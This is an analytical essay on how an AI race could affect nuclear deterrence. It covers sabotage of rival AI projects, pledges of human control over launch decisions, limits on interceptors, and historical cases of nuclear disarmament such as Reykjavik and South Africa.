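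*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, especially if the leading state cannot credibly promise restraint. The paper also questions whether the winner could dominate everyone else. Even if it could not, a government that mistakenly believed it was about to lose its deterrent could start a war.

History is more reassuring about deliberate attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union as the Soviet arsenal grew, and the Soviet Union did not carry out its threats against China in 1969. In both cases, however, the state under threat was the stronger one, and it could expect to remain secure if it waited while the weaker state caught up. A state falling behind in AI might not expect to remain secure by waiting.

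### Sabotaging a rival's AI programme

States could also act early, without attacking nuclear forces, by sabotaging a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. Under their proposal, if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on the computers training a model and, if those failed, bomb data centres. The prospect of sabotage would deter any state from trying. The paper argues that this already describes the relationship between the great powers, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing which actions would bring which response and by building data centres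 away from cities.

The proposal addresses the commitment problem because a threatened state would not have to trust the leader's promises. But it resembles mutual assured destruction much less than its name suggests. A nuclear explosion is hard to miss, while a saboteur has to act before a dangerous AI system exists. Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem in a 2025 article. Governments would have to judge a rival's progress from indirect signs such as chip purchases, so they could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one.

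Sabotage may also delay the leader only briefly. If each successful attack set the leader back two months, the saboteur would need six a year to stop the leader's progress completely. Pimpale thinks a lagging state could disrupt chip supplies, corrupt training data or interfere with training runs, but only if it began early. Once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable system, it can keep copies in many places, so bombing one data centre will not destroy them all.

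Stuxnet's damage to Iran's centrifuges shows that sabotage can delay a strategic programme without immediately starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Missile strikes on American or Chinese data centres would hit a nuclear power's territory, and that country might mistake them for the start of a larger attack. The threat of covert sabotage is therefore more believable than the threat of bombing, but less likely to stop a determined rival.

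### Pledges of human control

Governments have made more progress on keeping people in charge of nuclear launches. Britain, France and the United States committed to this in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Western studies that Su and colleagues cite find broad support for this principle among Russian experts.

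In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi reached a wider but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, but he did not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says only that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

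These pledges make it harder for a government to openly threaten automated launch. But states have not agreed which decisions a human must make. An officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is technically in control, but may simply trust the machine. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient. He wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI, accept independent audits and move away from plans for rapid retaliation.

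Pledges to keep launch decisions under human control would be difficult to verify, because a state could change its launch software without altering anything a satellite can see. The pledges also don't protect a deterrent, because a state could keep them and still use AI to track its rival's submarines.

### Limits on interceptors, sensors and AI

The ABM Treaty is the main precedent for protecting deterrents by agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have no more than two missile defence sites each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site with 100 interceptors. Each side could check compliance by satellite because the radars and launchers were large and took years to build. The treaty removed one reason to build more missiles, but both sides went on adding warheads for more than a decade.

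A similar limit on orbital interceptors would be practical, because a state could not launch thousands of them in secret. Sensors are harder to limit because the same radar satellite can monitor crops, shipping or mobile launchers. Better software could also make existing satellites and sonar arrays more dangerous without any visible change. This gap is serious because an attacker usually gains more from finding the last few submarines than from adding interceptors.

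Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign such a treaty, arguing that only the lagging state would benefit. But launch on warning, automated retaliation and sabotage would endanger the leader too, and it might accept some limits to avoid them. Agreement would be hardest to reach if the leader expected to gain primacy soon or thought its rival was bluffing.

It would also need a way to make promises about AI believable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove how they were being used, or block forbidden uses, without revealing other secrets. Inspectors would check random samples of the chips. If 1,000 chips had been tampered with, testing one chip in every 1,000 would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling could therefore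 help expose a large secret project, but a single compromised chip might be enough to steal a powerful model.

Aarne and Petrie consider a pledge not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. The pledge could list known threats, such as advanced missile defence, but verifying that nobody was developing an unforeseen one would require monitoring a country's entire research system. A state lagging in AI would also be much weaker by the time such a technology appeared, so it might prefer to press early for broader terms, such as caps on computing power or a right to use the leader's best models.

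Another option is a mutual veto, in which each side could switch off much of the other's AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a version of mutual sabotage in which a lagging state could stop a rival's project without bombing anything. But the more a country's economy and armed forces depended on AI, the more damage the veto could do, and a state might use it to disable its rival at the start of a war.

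## Whether states would give up nuclear weapons that no longer deter

Governments that feared losing their deterrent have so far responded by building more weapons. They might choose differently if the deterrent had already failed, depending on how it failed. Nuclear weapons could become obsolete in four ways. An enemy could destroy them before their owner used them, or intercept them in flight. Non-nuclear weapons could become better than nuclear weapons at deterring attack. Or nuclear weapons could still prevent invasion while wealth, technology and conventional force decided everything else.

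### Four kinds of obsolescence

The table gives the most likely choice for three kinds of owner. These are rough judgements, because few states have been in any of these positions.

| How the weapons lose value | AI leader | Lagging great power | Small nuclear state |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy can destroy them | Unlikely to happen | Hide them better and rebuild | Keep them unless the threat or the offer is very large |
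| An enemy can intercept them | Unlikely to happen | Find other ways to deliver them | Keep them to threaten neighbours |
| Non-nuclear weapons deter better | Cut deeply and press others to do the same | Keep them until it has similar weapons | Keep them to offset its weakness |
| They prevent invasion but decide little else | Keep a smaller force | Keep them and spend more on other things | Keep them or sell them |

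An arsenal that one enemy can destroy may still be worth keeping, because other rivals may be unable to destroy it and the enemy may doubt that its attack would work. But a vulnerable arsenal also gives the enemy a reason to strike. Suppose the weapons cut the chance of an invasion from 10 per cent to 6 per cent but add a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear strike to destroy them. If an invasion would do the owner 500 units of harm and the strike 1,000, the weapons prevent 20 units of expected harm and add 10. If the chance of the strike rose to 3 per cent, they would add 30, and the owner would be safer without them.

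North Korea may be the closest real case. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* describes its arsenal as very small and highly vulnerable, without the secure second-strike forces that Russia and China have. North Korea has kept building warheads and missiles anyway.

Interception puts less pressure on the owner because its weapons are safe on the ground. It has no reason to fire them early and can take its time finding another way to deliver them. A defence also protects only the places it covers. If the United States could stop every North Korean ICBM, North Korea could still threaten Seoul and Tokyo with shorter-range missiles.

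If a state's non-nuclear weapons deterred better than its nuclear ones, it might become safer by giving up the nuclear ones. Erästö (2021), in *New Technologies and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that states could most easily reduce the role of nuclear weapons where they only supplement strong conventional forces, as American nuclear weapons do in Europe and Asia. States that rely on nuclear weapons to make up for conventional weakness would find it hardest to give them up.

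### The case for replacing nuclear weapons

In 1997, the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich made an early case for replacing nuclear weapons with conventional ones in *Forging a Path to a Post-Nuclear U.S. Military*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argued that conventional weapons were finally catching up with nuclear weapons. The US Eighth Air Force struck about 50 strategic targets in Germany in all of 1943, while coalition aircraft struck more than three times as many on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War.

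Krepinevich wanted a new American triad of long-range conventional weapons, electronic attack and a smaller nuclear force. He thought small nuclear powers would find an American conventional threat easier to believe than a nuclear one, and would be less likely to answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. The United States could therefore make large nuclear cuts without waiting for Russia.

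However, he did not expect nuclear weapons to disappear. He thought nothing else could threaten to destroy an entire society, and that weaker states would keep them as a cheap way to counter advanced conventional weapons. He expected further cuts to become very difficult once arsenals fell to hundreds of warheads. He also estimated that going from 3,500 warheads to 2,000 would eventually save the United States only $4 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of its defence budget at the time.

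Nitze (1999), who had once warned of a "window of vulnerability", saw no compelling reason in *A Threat Mostly To Ourselves* for the United States to keep any nuclear weapons, whatever other states did. He could think of no situation in which using them would be wise, even in retaliation, because they would kill so many innocent people. He wrote that American conventional weapons could land within three feet of their aim point, close enough for the modern equivalent of a stick of dynamite to destroy most targets.

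This is a good argument against using nuclear weapons, but the states that own them value them mainly as a threat. Nitze also proposed that the United States use conventional weapons to destroy the nuclear arsenals of "rogue states" if intelligence showed that those states planned to use them for aggression. Any state that expected such an attack would have a strong reason to hide its weapons and build more.

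Sauer's *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024) extends the argument to hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and AI. He thinks the conventional weapons of the early twentieth century were too weak to deter the world wars, while nuclear weapons are so destructive that threats to use them are not very credible. Fast, accurate conventional missiles fall between the two, and a state could use them in proportion to an attack and within the laws of war. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, already relies on such missiles, alongside American protection, to deter North Korea.

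Sauer also thinks that AI and other new technologies could speed up abolition by making nuclear forces more vulnerable. He accepts that this vulnerability could first tempt a state to use its weapons before it lost them, and that no nuclear power is likely to switch to conventional deterrence soon. His argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that a single invulnerable nuclear weapon is enough to deter an attack. The two are compatible only if nuclear threats are believable as a response to a nuclear attack or an invasion but not to anything smaller.

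*Imagining Deterrence Without Nuclear Weapons* (The Strategist, 2024) gives AI a larger role. It proposes a non-nuclear "disarming strike", in which a state would threaten to disable an aggressor's leadership, communications, supply lines and main weapons within minutes. AI would choose the targets and coordinate cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, and swarms of drones and missiles. Hidden drones would survive a surprise attack and then retaliate. The article calls the result "mutually assured debilitation". It concedes that hackers or software errors could defeat such a system, and that leaders might use it more readily than nuclear weapons.

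### What conventional weapons cannot replace

States cannot easily threaten comparable damage with conventional weapons. Blast radius grows with the cube root of explosive yield, so a 100-kiloton nuclear warhead destroys an area about 3,400 times as large as a conventional warhead equivalent to half a tonne of TNT does, before counting fire and fallout. At $2 million each, the 3,400 conventional missiles needed to match that area would cost nearly $7 billion.

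Sauer answers that a state does not need to flatten cities, because precise attacks on industry, transport and command systems could cripple an enemy. The 2026 war against Iran casts doubt on this, because by American estimates at least half of Iran's missile launchers survived. A leader who expects to survive such a campaign might accept it if the potential gain were large enough.

Conventional threats are also easier to doubt. Erästö points out that they depend on numbers, tactics, command and morale as well as on the quality of the weapons. AI could add to the doubt, because to frighten an opponent a state would have to reveal what its systems can do, which would help the opponent find a defence. The Strategist describes an advantage in keeping some capabilities secret, but a state cannot deter an enemy with a weapon the enemy doesn't know about.

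A state that falls behind in conventional weapons may rely more on its nuclear ones. According to Erästö, Russia did this in the 1990s when it fell behind the United States in precision weapons. By the mid-2010s it had new precision missiles and seemed to be relying somewhat less on nuclear weapons. Sauer notes that in 2017 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said deterrence might gradually shift to non-nuclear weapons. Russia's many nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine suggest that the shift did not get far. Conventional weapons might replace nuclear ones as a deterrent between states with similar conventional forces, but a large lead in AI would make those forces less similar.

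Conventional missiles can also make a state fear being disarmed. A missile accurate enough to replace a nuclear weapon against a bunker may also be able to destroy a silo. Russia and China already cite American precision weapons as one reason for their nuclear build-ups. The Strategist's disarming strike is not meant to target nuclear weapons, but the same leaders and communications systems often control both nuclear and conventional forces. A government that suddenly lost contact with its commanders could not be sure that its nuclear weapons were safe.

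Sauer points out that this danger would disappear in a world without nuclear weapons. But until then, states would have to live with shrinking nuclear arsenals while conventional missiles improved.

### Reagan's plan and the Reykjavik summit

The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to abolishing their nuclear weapons in 1986, and failed largely because of a similar problem. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) had asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" through missile defence. He hoped this would lead to agreements to eliminate the weapons, but admitted that a state with both defences and offensive weapons could appear to be planning an attack.

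In January 1986, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) reports that many American officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it. The two leaders met that October in Reykjavik.

*Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (US State Department, 1986) is the American record of the two leaders' last session. Both sides proposed halving their long-range nuclear weapons in five years. Gorbachev wanted to eliminate the rest in the next five, while the American draft would have eliminated only ballistic missiles. Reagan then said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and the US secretary of state, George Shultz, said, "Let's do it."

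The agreement collapsed over whether both sides should confine tests of space-based defences to laboratories for ten years, as Gorbachev insisted. Reagan was willing to wait ten years before deploying defences but refused to restrict the tests. He argued that defences could not threaten anyone once the missiles were gone, and that they would insure against a future madman who built new ones. Gorbachev feared that the United States would develop a way to neutralise the Soviet arsenal while the Soviet Union was dismantling it.

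Cutting an arsenal by treaty helps the other side's missile defence in the same way a first strike does, by leaving fewer warheads to stop. Gorbachev therefore had reason to worry about even a poor defence in the last years of the cuts. Reagan was also right that a defence would be useful after the weapons were eliminated, because a state that cheated would probably have only a few.

In *Reykjavik*, Blanton and Savranskaya attribute the failure largely to a lack of trust. Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev that the American defences probably would not work and would be cheap to counter. Reagan repeatedly offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. Less than three weeks later, Gorbachev was ready to allow some tests outside the laboratory, but by then the American government was retreating from the whole idea.

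Even a deal on testing might not have lasted. The American military and US allies were alarmed that Reagan had been prepared to give up nuclear deterrence. According to HuffPost's *Did Reagan Favor Abolishing Nuclear Weapons?*, Reagan himself soon endorsed a paper on why the United States could not commit to eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. Britain, France and China, which also had nuclear weapons, had not taken part in the talks.

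### Four states that gave up nuclear weapons

Four states have given up nuclear weapons on their territory, but only South Africa had built its own.

| State | Weapons given up | Who could launch them | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 6 bombs | South Africa | Fewer threats, and an end to isolation |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 long-range warheads | Russia | Recognition, aid and security promises |
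| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 long-range warheads | Russia | Recognition, aid and the legacy of Soviet tests |
| Belarus | 81 single-warhead missiles | Russia | Recognition, aid and opposition to nuclear weapons after Chernobyl |

The CIA's *South Africa* (1993) reports President F. W. de Klerk's announcement that the country had assembled six of seven planned nuclear weapons between 1974 and 1989, then decided to dismantle them because regional threats had fallen. In Gulf News' *South Africa*, de Klerk says the collapse of Soviet communism removed one of the government's central concerns and made it a good time to negotiate with neighbouring countries. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* adds that he had always seriously doubted whether the weapons made sense.

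If foreign forces had threatened South Africa, it would have exploded a nuclear bomb underground, hoping to persuade the United States to step in. It had never planned to win a war with its bombs. The government was also preparing to end apartheid and wanted to escape international isolation. Some observers suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to a black majority government. The weapons had lost much of their value because the threat had faded, not because a rival had found a way to destroy or intercept them.

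Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited Soviet weapons in 1991, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine could probably have gained control of some of its weapons eventually, at great expense and at the risk of losing Western aid and recognition. All three had sent their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia promised in 1994 to respect their borders, and Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power stations.

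Ukraine comes closest to being a state that disarmed because its nuclear weapons had little military value, since it could not use the ones it gave up. But it had been unable to use them since the day it inherited them, and an adversary's technological progress was not the cause. Any state that considers trading its nuclear weapons for promises will know that Russia later seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

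### America's biological weapons

The United States has given up a weapon of mass destruction partly because it had little military use for it. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Tests in the Pacific had suggested that the weapons could sicken people over a large area, but their effects depended on the weather and could take days to appear. The United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation for a biological attack. Officials also worried that American research would help poorer countries obtain a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

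A state with a large lead in AI might reason the same way about nuclear weapons. If it had a better deterrent, it would lose little by disarming and would have a strong interest in keeping nuclear weapons away from weaker states. Those states would have an interest in keeping or acquiring them.

The decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. The United States still had a deterrent because it had kept its nuclear weapons. A state that gave up nuclear weapons would have no stronger weapon to fall back on if others cheated, unless it had gained one through AI.

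### Coercion below the nuclear threshold

A leading state may not need to defeat a rival's arsenal if it can get what it wants without provoking a nuclear response. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how such a state could build overwhelming conventional forces and then make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. In one example, the United States uses AI-generated propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat. The leading state could also slow a rival's industry and research with automated attacks that it could plausibly deny.

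The leading state would have difficulty knowing when to stop making demands. A leader might tolerate a great deal, then react violently to a minor demand that seemed to threaten the regime or offend national honour. If each of 20 demands carried a 1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, the total chance would be about 18 per cent. AI might help the leading state predict or influence the other side's decisions, but according to the essay, the target's own AI advisers would probably expose much of the manipulation. A state that depended on foreign AI would be less protected.

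The leading state could also outgrow its rival. If one economy grew by 30 per cent a year and another by 2 per cent, the ratio between them would increase about elevenfold in a decade. The poorer state's nuclear weapons might still prevent an invasion, but they would not help it sell goods, buy advanced chips or keep its allies.

Kritik Bakış argues that nuclear powers may need to rely more on stopping attacks and less on threatening to retaliate. A government that agreed could spend more on drones, air defence and AI while keeping enough warheads to prevent an invasion. Its nuclear weapons might then go out of use slowly, as battleships did. Krepinevich notes that major navies stopped building battleships once aircraft carriers had overtaken them, but the United States did not retire its last ones until 1992.

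A small state might instead sell its arsenal. Ukraine received fuel and aid for giving up its warheads, and a country made much richer by AI could offer far more, including a share of its technology. The seller would mainly worry that the payments would stop once it had nothing left to sell. Spreading the payments over many years would not solve this, but keeping a few warheads until the last payment might help.

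### Disarmament by force

A government disarms voluntarily if it expects to be at least as well off without the weapons. To force it to disarm, a dominant power only has to make refusal look worse. Let a be the chance that the dominant power attacks if the owner refuses, and L the damage from that attack. Let b be the chance that it exploits the owner's weakness later if the owner complies, and E the resulting loss. The owner does better to comply if

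a × L > b × E

If L is 1,000, E is 400 and b is 0.5, the expected loss from complying is 200. The expected loss from refusing is 100 if the chance of attack is 10 per cent and 300 if it is 30 per cent. A large lead in AI could raise a by making an attack more likely to succeed, but it could also raise b, because nobody could hold such a powerful state to its promises. An offer to disarm in stages, with other great powers as guarantors, might lower b.

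Erästö doubts that threats could make North Korea disarm while it fears an attack, since this fear seems to have driven it to build the bomb. A war might disarm it, but Erästö thinks this would give China, Russia and others more reason to keep strong arsenals. Her objection is persuasive as long as those states can protect their weapons, but a state that could disarm all its rivals would have no such reason to hold back.

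Such a state could end up as the only nuclear power. It would need its own weapons less than before, but they would cost little to keep and would be insurance against a rival that rebuilt its arsenal. The United States was the only nuclear power in 1946, when it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled nuclear technology everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

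Disarmed states might also turn to other weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a desperate state could try to preserve deterrence with an engineered disease, or with a huge bomb that it would detonate on its own territory to spread radiation around the world. The risk of mass killing might therefore not fall even if nuclear missiles became obsolete.

### The last holdout

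Abolition would become harder as it neared completion. Twenty hidden warheads make little difference while the world has more than 12,000, but they would give their owner a nuclear monopoly once all the others were gone. Sechser and Fuhrmann's work on coercion suggests that a state that cheated might gain less from its monopoly than people fear, but few governments would disarm on that evidence.

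States could also rebuild their nuclear weapons after abolition, because they would still know how to make them. Schelling warned in 2009 that former nuclear powers would keep plans to rearm quickly, and that a crisis could set off a race in which the first to finish might attack the others. AI could shorten the race by speeding up design and manufacture.

The Carnegie Endowment lists Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies as too threatened to consider giving up their nuclear deterrents. One state's refusal could lead to others. If China kept its weapons, India would probably keep its own, and Pakistan would then do the same. RUSI's *Reducing Global Reliance on Nuclear Deterrence* argues that leaders must first believe they can be about as secure while relying less on nuclear weapons.

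Erästö proposes that the United States and Russia begin by cutting their arsenals to a few hundred weapons each, enough to retaliate but not to fight a long nuclear war. China says it will join talks once those two countries have made substantial cuts. But Russia is unlikely to cut its warheads below the number of American interceptors, so Erästö also wants a treaty limiting missile defences. Sauer adds that abolition would require the participation of every nuclear-armed state, intrusive inspections, sanctions for cheating and limits on conventional weapons.

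South Africa shows that inspectors can check a small programme. Waldo Stumpf, of the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, notes that South Africa had dismantled its weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then had to use records and measurements to work out whether the country had declared all its bomb material. The agency found no sign that any was missing, but South Africa had made only enough for a few bombs and was keen to cooperate.

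With larger arsenals, inspectors could miscount much more material. The world has more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. A 1 per cent error in inspectors' estimates would be 12 tonnes, enough for about 480 bombs at 25 kilograms each.

AI could help inspectors search satellite images for signs of secret nuclear work. Finding a finished warhead would be much harder than finding a mobile launcher, because a warhead can be hidden in a basement and thick shielding can block most of its radiation. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the missiles, trained crews and maintenance that a usable force needs.

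Somebody would also have to act if inspectors found a hidden arsenal. The UN Security Council could not easily do so, because each of its five permanent members is a nuclear power that can veto action against itself. Erästö suggests that a reformed group of major powers might have the right to destroy new arsenals with precision weapons, while a shared missile defence protected everyone. If one state were far ahead in AI, it would probably supply most of the weapons for both the strikes and the defence, and the other states would have to trust it not to use them against states that had kept the agreement.
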